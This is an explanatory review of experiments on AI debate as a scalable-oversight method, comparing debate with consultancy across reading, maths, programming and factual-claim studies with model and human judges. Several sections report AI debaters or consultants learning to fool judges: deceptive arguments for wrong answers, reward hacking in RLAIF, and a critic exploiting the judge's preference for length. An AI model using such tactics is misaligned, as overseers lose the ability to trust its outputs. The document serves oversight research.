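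Skill had the opposite effect in consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The more often consultants won, the less accurate the judge became, and with the strongest consultants the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right only 54% of the time. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' original training had already made them good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so optimising for persuasion had more room to improve arguments for wrong answers, perhaps by letting the consultant try out deceptive approaches. But the debaters had the same original training and improved more when defending correct answers. If the explanation is right, having an opponent must have made deceptive approaches less effective.

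Some of the fall in judge accuracy under consultancy follows arithmetically from the consultant's higher win rate. The consultant argues for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong answer in the other half. If it wins 90% of the time overall, it must win at least 80% of the sessions in which it is wrong. The judge is then correct in at most 100% of one half and 20% of the other, so accuracy cannot exceed 60%. At a win rate of 100%, accuracy is exactly 50%. Debate has no such ceiling, because two copies of a model debating each other always average a 50% win rate, however persuasive the model is.

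*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* suggests that the GPT-4-Turbo judge was too ready to believe what it read, since it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A more sceptical judge might not have become less accurate. The paper also calls the upward trend for debate ambiguous among debaters at the level of GPT-4.

### Human judges saw only a few levels of skill

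All of these curves come from model judges, but Khan and colleagues ran one experiment in January 2024 in which people judged weaker debaters, and reported it in an appendix. The debaters were Claude 2.1, which chose among four drafts and had a rating of 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which chose among 16 and had a rating of −60. The same group of judges made 519 judgements on 32 questions, covering consultancies as well as debates.

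People judged debates between these weaker models less accurately than they had judged any earlier batch of debates between GPT-4 models. The weaker models were also less persuasive as consultants, so the human results show the same trend as the model results. Michael and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this trend, since their judges did better with human debaters than with GPT-4, which was worse at finding quotes.

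Three skill levels are too few to establish how judge accuracy varies with debater skill, and the results don't follow the ratings. Claude 2.1 was rated 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo and 139 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo, so its results should have been closer to GPT-4-Turbo's, but human judges had very similar results with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers concluded that different things persuade people and models. The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is also inexact, because the questions were different and the models differed in more than persuasiveness.

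Extra optimisation of the GPT-4 debaters did not clearly make human judges more accurate. Over several batches, the researchers moved from single drafts to the best of 16, and the final accuracy of 88% was within the range of earlier batches. The prompts, word limits and questions also changed between batches, which could have hidden a modest improvement.

### A smaller effect on other tasks

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks. Their debaters were four models of different strength (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5) and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four drafts. They sampled 512 pairings in which each debater gave only an opening argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged.

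Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one. Stronger debaters also tended to make the judge more accurate, but the effect was small, and clearer on tasks with a source text that the judge couldn't see. The advantage of arguing for the correct answer seemed to grow slightly with debater skill on those tasks, but showed no clear trend on the others. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a judge who can't see the source depends more on what the debaters say, so the quality of the debaters matters more.

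Choosing the best of four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly improve judge accuracy, much as with Ash and Birch in the invented example. Kenton and colleagues called this a mildly negative sign for training debaters, because best-of-N sampling is a quick stand-in for training. They had the debater's own model compare the drafts with one another, whereas in the earlier experiment Khan and colleagues scored each draft by how likely a model that hadn't seen the story was to vote for it.

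The ratings may be slightly unreliable. The Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers suspected the judges favoured text from their own family of models. The debates also had no rebuttals, so they could not show whether stronger debaters are better at exposing an opponent's mistakes.

These results support a complaint readers made about the earlier paper. Its title says that debating with more persuasive models "leads to more truthful answers", in the present tense and without naming a task. Someone who reads only the title, such as a policymaker, could conclude that persuasive AI is good for the truth in general. One reader proposed changing "leads" to "led". Others thought a short title could reasonably state the idea behind a paper. The abstract names the dataset, and Khan and colleagues discuss its narrowness at the end. But all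 the evidence for the effect of debater skill came from QuALITY, and Kenton and colleagues doubted the finding would extend reliably to other tasks.

### Training debaters to win

Choosing among drafts can only find arguments that a model was already likely to write, whereas training changes what the model writes and gives it far more opportunity to learn which arguments will fool a judge. Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 attempt to train debaters on QuALITY did not significantly improve judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the first attempt that did.

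The researchers, at New York University, started with a small model, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They first trained it to imitate transcripts of debates between people and between GPT-4 models, then had it debate a copy of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The researchers used the judge's confidence at the end of each branch to determine which speech had worked better, and trained the model to produce more speeches like that one. This stage of training used only the judge's reactions and no information about which answer was correct.

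GPT-4-Turbo, rather than a person, judged the trained debaters. It had been fine-tuned on people's verdicts from the two earlier human experiments. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time. Afterwards, it was less credulous and its confidence was better calibrated.

The fully trained debater won on 82.5% of questions against a version that had only imitated transcripts. Judge accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points after training, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶).

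On the Elo scale, that gain is small compared with the gain in skill. A win rate of 82.5% corresponds to about 270 rating points. Judge accuracy in debate averaged 77% across training, and raising it by 4 percentage points from there requires the gap between C and I to widen by only about 40 points. Nearly all the added skill would then have helped both sides equally. This comparison is rough, because a "win" in this experiment meant getting more of the judge's confidence over two debates with the answers swapped, which exaggerates the difference in ratings. Even so, the debater's skill grew far more than its advantage from arguing for the correct answer.

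The win rate of consultants trained in the same way also rose, from 36% to about 50%, but judge accuracy did not rise or fall as they improved. Khan and colleagues saw accuracy decline, and a plausible reason for the difference is that the judge here was more sceptical. Judge accuracy has a ceiling when a consultant wins 90% of its sessions, but not when it wins half.

After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. Consultants quoted less, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. GPT-4o, a different model with no special training as a judge, then judged the same speeches. It largely agreed with the original judge about which debaters were better (a correlation of 0.98), but agreed much less about consultants (0.51). This suggests that debaters learned to argue in ways that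 persuade judges in general, or at least closely related models, while consultants learned more about what persuades one particular judge.

There was little sign that debaters helped the judge by refuting each other. The judge was as accurate in single-round debates, where neither side could reply, as in two-round debates. Accuracy in double consultancy was 75%, only two percentage points below debate. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers side by side.

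### The 2026 training result

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran a larger training experiment, using mathematics instead of stories, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another model. Over time, the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rises while its work gets worse, a problem called reward hacking.

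A single model, in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution to a competition-style maths problem, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Unlike in the reading experiments, the solver chose its own answer and the critic did not have to defend an alternative.

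For comparison, the researchers trained one solver with the same judge but no critic, and another whose rewards came directly from the answer key. In the other two set-ups, they used the key only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Its solutions increasingly won votes for reasons unrelated to the mathematics, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key. With a critic, the verdicts remained reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7% on held-out problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the two comparison solvers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

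Kenton and colleagues considered the stability more important than the extra two points. A developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so does not know when to stop training. But this benefit is more modest than the one claimed in the 2024 paper's title. The percentages are the share of problems the solver got right. Debate slowed or prevented the decline in the judge's reliability as the debaters practised, but did not make the judge more reliable.

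Even that required limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

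They also summarise two other studies from 2026 with less encouraging results. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues selected among drafts instead of training their models. Having a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic more persuasive added little.

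Replies mattered more in the mathematics experiment than in the reading one, but only when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. With that judge, letting the solver answer the critic made the verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate. In preliminary trials with the ordinary judge, the reply made no difference.

In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when trained to do so itself. The researchers suspected that the judge was too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic, for the critic to learn how to convince it of the truth.

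## Debates in which neither side can quote proof

In the reading experiments, the judge could trust at least part of each transcript because software had checked the quotations against the story. A debater arguing about a logic puzzle or a computer program has no such text to quote. To see how much this matters, researchers have removed the quotes from reading debates and run debates on problems that the judge can see in full. Language models judged both kinds of experiment, so the results are only indirect evidence about human judges.

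### Reading debates without quotes

Khan and colleagues ran QuALITY debates in which the debaters could present only quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo served as both debaters and judge. The judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments and most accurate when it saw only quotes. Consultancy showed the same pattern.

Letting debaters argue freely helped the wrong side more than the right one. In the lighthouse example, a debater who can argue freely can show the judge the line about ten winters and falsely claim that the keeper said it, and the judge has no way to look up the speaker. A debater limited to quotes can only show the line. Khan and colleagues still allowed both quotes and arguments in their main experiments because people find such transcripts more natural to read.

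Khan and colleagues also limited their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is true, and the judge couldn't tell that it was invented. The honest debater could deny the story, but the judge couldn't check the denial either. They did not know how well debate would work when the evidence is spread across a scientific literature, or when a model has learned something it cannot cite.

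Kenton and colleagues concluded from the same test that checking quotes contributed more to accuracy on QuALITY than argument did. They doubted that people supervising very capable AI would have such a convenient tool. But the test puts argument at an unusual disadvantage, because it removes the quotes while keeping the story hidden, so the judge has nothing to check.

### Problems the judge can see in full

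A judge that has the whole problem can fall back on its own reasoning. Khan and colleagues also tested this kind of debate, using questions from ten public benchmarks. When GPT-4 both debated and judged, it was usually less accurate than when it answered the questions directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from GPT-4's debates on MMLU, a collection of school and university exam questions. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to build a persuasive case.

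Kenton and colleagues studied such problems on a larger scale. Five of their nine tasks were text questions with no hidden source: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA, school mathematics and formal logic. A sixth used college-level questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and four models of different strength judged the text tasks.

Debate produced more accurate judgements than consultancy on the text tasks and the image task. Whether it was better than letting the judge answer alone depended on the judge. On the text tasks:

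- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was more accurate alone.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, was more accurate alone.

Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the judges GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them, and concluded that debate had a small benefit or none. The one positive result is weak evidence, because four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time if debate had no effect.

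The researchers read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had picked the wrong answer. Half were logic problems, and in 11 of those 12 the judge had made a logical error. The debater on the correct side had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge had failed to take this into account. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the debater on the wrong side won by interpreting it to suit its answer. Another could not be settled without outside information that the judge could trust.

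Debate looked better when the model chose its own answer, as it would in ordinary use. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 84% of the text questions. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers but also accepted fewer of its right ones. These effects offset each other, so debate did not raise overall accuracy above consultancy. Rejecting more wrong answers would matter most to a developer who fears rewarding a confident mistake.

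Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges had too little practice, because developers train models to answer questions and not to judge debates. A 2024 post, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, supports this explanation. The experimenters fine-tuned judges on 500 debates between copies of GPT-4o and the right answers to the questions debated. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the same questions without the debates. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the judge chose between the right answer and a plausible wrong one.

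| Judge | No debate | Debate | Debate, best of four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.3% | 79.8% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 was no more accurate when judging any of the debaters than the fine-tuned judge that saw no debate. So models can learn to use arguments that contain no verified quotes. But the training required an answer key, and it failed when the training data included debates between weaker models. The experimenters presumed that the judge had learned to ignore the debaters.

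The results don't transfer easily to people. Model judges already know a good deal about exam subjects, so their unaided accuracy is hard to beat. A person who knows less has more to gain from the debaters but may also find them harder to follow. Kenton and colleagues called this a key uncertainty.

### A proposer and a critic

More capable models gave clearer results in 2026. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by researchers at Palaestra Research and an independent colleague, used a looser form of debate in which neither model has to defend an answer it believes is false. One model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a second copy, the critic, decides whether to agree with the solution. Both may then argue further before a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct.

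The problems were 976 tasks from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the problem and the full solution. The answer key was the hidden tests for the programming tasks and the hidden grid for the puzzles. A month later, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), by the same researchers, added competition mathematics.

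They scored judges by macro-F1 because some judges approve nearly everything. Suppose 60.8% of solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 60.8%, although it has not caught a single error. An F1 score combines precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that are right) with recall (the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

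Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The judge that approves everything scores 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

In the table, "defence" means that the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic, which is consultancy with a freely chosen answer.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
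|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
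| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes for debate, because the judge did clearly better with the full debate than with only the proposer's defence. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the defence had made the judge worse, and the judge did about as well with the solution alone (0.750) as with the full debate (0.746). Debate therefore helped in four rows compared with showing the judge only the solution.

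The gain came mostly from catching more errors. In the three successful pairings on programs and puzzles, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in consultancy, while it rejected correct ones about as often.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the program pairings where debate failed, the critic was only about as good at this as the judge working alone, so it could add little. To test this explanation, the researchers showed the same transcripts to a larger judge, Qwen3.5-122B instead of Qwen3.5-35B. The judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. Debate's advantage shrank because the larger judge could find the errors itself and needed the critic much less.

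The benefit also did not come just from having a second model work on the problem. When the researchers gave the judge two consultants who each solved the problem and defended their own solution, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

Rebuttals after the critique made almost no difference. In the successful pairings on programs and puzzles, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic has usually said what is wrong with the solution in its first message, and if the judge is willing to examine that point, another round rarely adds anything new. This holds for verdicts on finished solutions. Models trained to win debates might learn to use later rounds better.

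A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the setup was a grader with extra help, not adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that their game was not adversarial. This matters for oversight because a critic that is free to agree has no incentive to invent faults. The experiment therefore shows how much a weaker judge can learn from a capable and mostly sincere critic, but not what happens when the critic tries to mislead the judge.

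The same reader worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, since it rewards judges who give both verdicts about equally often. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting ordinary accuracy. By that measure, debate still beat consultancy by about 11 percentage points on the puzzles, and by 7.6 points on programs with the larger Qwen pair. On mathematics, debate's lead with the larger Qwen pair was only 2.5 points.

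### Checking a claim and deferring to it

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. The critic says the program fails on the list −3, −5. A judge who checks this claim follows the program through the list, finds that it returns 0, and marks the program wrong. A judge who defers to the critic writes that the critic has found a problem with negative numbers, and also marks the program wrong.

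The two judges reach different verdicts when the critic is mistaken. If the critic says that the program fails on the input 3, 5, the judge who checks finds that it correctly returns 5 and dismisses the objection, while the judge who defers to the critic rejects the program because of the mistaken objection.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports how often judges worked through the problem themselves, based on their written verdicts. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges did so in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, in both consultancy and full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies, 31% of debates, and 16% of cases where it saw only the first critique. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 67%, 53% and 25% respectively. Once a critic had spoken, these two judges tended to summarise what each side had said.

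But these rates can overstate how independent a judge is. A model can write out a long verification that happens to end where the critic did, and the rates cover only verdicts that turned out to be right. What the judge does when the critic is wrong is a better test. Write c for the share of cases in which the critic is right, a for the judge's accuracy in those cases, and b for its accuracy in the rest. Then:

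judge accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × b

A judge who always defers to the critic (a = 1, b = 0) is as accurate as the critic. In an invented example, the critic is right 85% of the time. A judge who checks the critic's claims, and who is right in 95% of cases where the critic is right (a = 0.95) and 60% of cases where the critic is wrong (b = 0.6), is right about 90% of the time overall.

Elasky and colleagues later published the judges' recall for both situations:

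| Debater and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The larger Qwen pair had the biggest drop, although its judge had appeared to check nearly every solution. Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, even though they had been told to verify the solution themselves.

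That somewhat overstates what the figures show. A judge who always agreed with the critic would score 0 when the critic was wrong, but these judges scored about a half. Problems the critic gets wrong are also likely to be harder for the judge, so accuracy would drop somewhat on them even if the judge never read the critique. The judge and critic also came from the same model family and may share blind spots.

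Still, the judges added little of their own. In the pairings on programs and puzzles where debate helped, they scored within three points of the critic, so a developer could have got similar verdicts by asking the critic alone. The judges must have lost about as much by overruling the critic when it was right as they gained by overruling it when it was wrong. The reason to keep a separate judge is that the critic may not always be honest, and then it matters a great deal whether the judge checks the critic's claims or defers to them.

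These figures cover a few model pairs. A person could easily trace the short program above, but might give up on a 200-line program and accept the critic's claim without checking it. Experiments with model judges cannot show how often people would do that.

### Resolving the disagreement first

If a weak judge cannot tell which of two experts is right, the experts might do better to resolve the disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, built a procedure on this idea, drawing on how human mediators work. Two models start with different answers. In each round they look for the crux, the specific premise or step that their disagreement depends on, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a judge gives the final answer.

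The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three sets of expert-level questions with no hidden text. The judges were language models that lacked the consultants' expertise. They were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% in standard debate.

Most of the theoretical advantage comes from cases that never reach the judge as a dispute. If the judge nearly always accepts an answer that both models endorse, then:

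judge accuracy ≈ share of cases where both end on the right answer + share where they still disagree × chance that the judge picks the right side

Suppose the models agree on the right answer in 40% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 15%, and remain divided in 45%. A judge who accepts any agreed answer and otherwise guesses is right in 40% + 22.5%, or 62.5%, of cases. In standard debate neither side may concede, so the same judge must guess every time and is right in 50% of cases. This invented example shows how accuracy can rise without the judge understanding anything better.

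The procedure depends on honest participants. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that debate would be just as vulnerable to a dishonest model. This seems to overlook that each model in a zero-sum debate gains by exposing the other's lies. Disagreement resolution removes that incentive, and a stubborn or deceptive model could wait for its honest partner to give way. Discussion can also lead both models to the same mistake, leaving the judge with a consensus and little reason to doubt it.

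Even so, searching for a crux could help in an adversarial debate, as it does in the 2018 prime-counting game. A person who cannot follow a whole physics derivation may be able to check one disputed step.

### What can take the place of a quotation

A verified quote is useful because the judge doesn't have to trust the debater who presents it. Other kinds of evidence have the same property. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters could use simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics.

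A debater can use a calculation in place of a quotation if the judge can repeat it. In a dispute over a loan, one debater may claim that a monthly rate of 2% comes to 24% a year. The other can ask the judge to multiply 1.02 by itself twelve times, which gives about 1.268, or an annual rate of 26.8%. The judge has to understand compounding but can check the answer without knowing which debater is more reliable.

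Running a program avoids errors in the judge's arithmetic. This would have helped in the contest experiments, where judges had to trace programs without running them. In one group of cases, the critic had agreed that the solution was correct, but the Qwen judge overruled both debaters after they had argued further. It tended to make up an example on which the program supposedly failed, often with mistakes in the arithmetic. Running the program on that example would have exposed those mistakes.

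A counterexample can be stronger evidence than a quote. Both debaters in the lighthouse example had genuine quotations, but a single input on which a program gives the wrong output proves that the program is wrong. However, a proposer whose solution is correct has no single example that proves it, which fits the finding that critics mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions.

All three kinds of evidence require an agreed standard for what counts as a wrong result. Even in programming, that standard can be faulty. When the Palaestra researchers ran debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the transcripts showed that some of the official tests did not match the written task descriptions. The researchers had to correct the answer key before they could say which judges were right.

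## Human judges on disputed or unfamiliar factual claims

Two studies have tested whether debate helps people judge claims when there is no hidden text and there are no verified quotes. One recruited people with definite views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. The other asked people about technologies that few of them knew well. In both, judges moved towards the right answer on average after a debate, but by much less than judges did on reading-comprehension questions.

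### Claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues screened 650 people through Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, and chose 68 as judges. Half the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus.

The 121 claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset of claims that experts had labelled true or false by comparing them with journal articles. The researchers removed claims whose wording gave the answer away or whose truth might change over time. A typical claim is that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks, which a judge could not settle just by believing that masks work.

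Judges first marked a claim as true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, either as two debaters or as one consultant with a randomly assigned side. In both formats it cited reference material that the researchers had supplied. Judges could ask questions in each round and then answered again. The researchers ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

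Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The ten-point difference in final accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The last two columns of the table give shares of all sessions, and the shares for sceptical judges are derived from Rahman and colleagues' other published figures.

| Judges | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
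|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate, so final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges, but only 4.7 points higher for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues base their claim that mainstream judges benefited most from debate on this comparison with consultancy.

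The sceptics' 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). One figure caption gives p < 0.01, but chance could easily produce a difference that small in 437 sessions. The researchers also suggest that debate may even out the performance of the two belief groups, but their test of this, which accounts for the same person judging several claims, was not significant either (p = 0.13).

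Debate was no better than consultancy at helping judges correct mistakes. Across both groups, judges changed a wrong answer to a right one in 74 debates and 79 consultancies. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 43 debates and 85 consultancies, so debate's advantage came almost entirely from judges abandoning fewer right answers.

An early version of the paper, from June 2025, tested climate claims only with model judges. Rahman and colleagues added human judges on climate for the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They report that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point advantage was on COVID-19, so the advantage on climate was presumably around 4 points. If the climate experiment had as many sessions as the COVID-19 one, a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

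### How far judges followed a single adviser

Judges in the COVID-19 study sided with the consultant in 73% of sessions. They were right 84% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The human consultants in Michael and colleagues' reading experiment misled judges less often, with judges getting 60% of sessions right when the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

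In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges switched answers in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with their first answer. This doesn't support the paper's suggestion that judges often resisted such consultants. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, 61% of mainstream judges and 39% of sceptics gave up their answer. Sceptics were almost as willing as mainstream judges to accept a correction from a consultant who was right (72% against 78%), so they were not simply more stubborn. These percentages come from between 40 and 76 sessions each, too few to say much about why the groups differed.

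As in the reading experiments, the comparison depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. By the same calculation as for Michael and colleagues' experiment, a consultant who was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate here, compared with about 86% in their experiment. An ordinary assistant with access to the same journal articles might well be right that often.

### Technologies that few people know well

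Someone with an opinion on COVID-19 has probably heard many of the arguments before. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten subjects on which they expected opinions to be weaker, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror molecules, which are mirror images of the molecules found in living things. For each subject, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

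Each subject also had one pair of general statements, used to find out what each judge believed beforehand. One general pair is about whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. A specific pair on the same subject is about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. A person who thinks supersonic aircraft have never worked will find the false statement more plausible. Across the human experiments, judges' general beliefs matched their specific answers 67% of the time.

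Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each had three turns of up to 100 words and no source text to quote. The debater on the false side had to stay consistent with the false general statement. In the supersonic debate, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that a 1973 American ban had already closed profitable routes to it. The other replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle this at once, but judges were told not to look anything up, so anyone else must decide which debater to believe.

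The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person judged one debate or consultancy. In the main debate condition, 38 of 92 people were right before the debate (41.3%) and 53 were right afterwards (57.6%). This improvement was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). In consultancy, 41 of 80 people were right beforehand (51.3%) and 39 afterwards (48.8%).

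### Whether debate did better than consultancy

The two groups in the technology study finished closer together than these changes suggest, because the debate group started ten points lower. Carro and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether human judges' final accuracy differed between debate and consultancy. Judges were right in 53 of 92 cases with debate and 39 of 80 with consultancy. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.3, so chance could easily produce this nine-point gap. The debate group's accuracy was also not reliably better than a coin toss (p ≈ 0.18).

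The debate group's low starting accuracy may also have inflated its gain. The group began with 54 wrong answers and 38 right ones, so even random changes of mind would have raised accuracy. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, the 23 people who switched would have made about 13.5 corrections and 9.5 new mistakes, a net gain of four answers. They actually made 19 corrections and four new mistakes, a net gain of 15.

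So the low start could explain about a quarter of the improvement. The rest is better evidence for debate than the final accuracy is, because judges who read a debate were much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Consultancy had no such effect, since 16 of the 34 people who switched answers moved to the right one and 18 to the wrong one.

Another 232 people in the same study read debates of the same kind and gave their own verdicts before going on to a discussion. Combined with the main group, they make 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly above chance. This ten-point gain is smaller than the 16 points in the main condition, but more reliable because the sample is larger. Final accuracy is still not significantly different from that in consultancy (p ≈ 0.11), partly because only 80 people took part in consultancies.

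Judges read the debates as finished transcripts but questioned the consultant in a live chat, so the lack of an opponent may not be the only reason the consultancy results were poor. Khan and colleagues found that letting judges ask questions made no difference in debates, which suggests the format mattered little, though their judges had far more practice.

### Starting from a mistaken belief

A judge's general belief made a large difference in the technology study. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the correct general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the mistaken one. Carro and colleagues treat these group results as descriptive because neither change was significant after statistical correction. In all of their human experiments, people who started with a mistaken belief were still right less than half the time after the debate.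 The debates corrected many individual answers, but these judges remained less accurate than the others.

The two belief groups in the COVID-19 study began with almost the same accuracy, 64.2% and 62.0% in the debate sessions. Sceptics did not make many more errors than mainstream judges, presumably because a general view about the pandemic rarely settles whether a specific claim about masks or vaccines is true. The study therefore shows that debate works about equally well for both groups, but it shows less about whether debate can overcome a belief that leads someone to the wrong answer.

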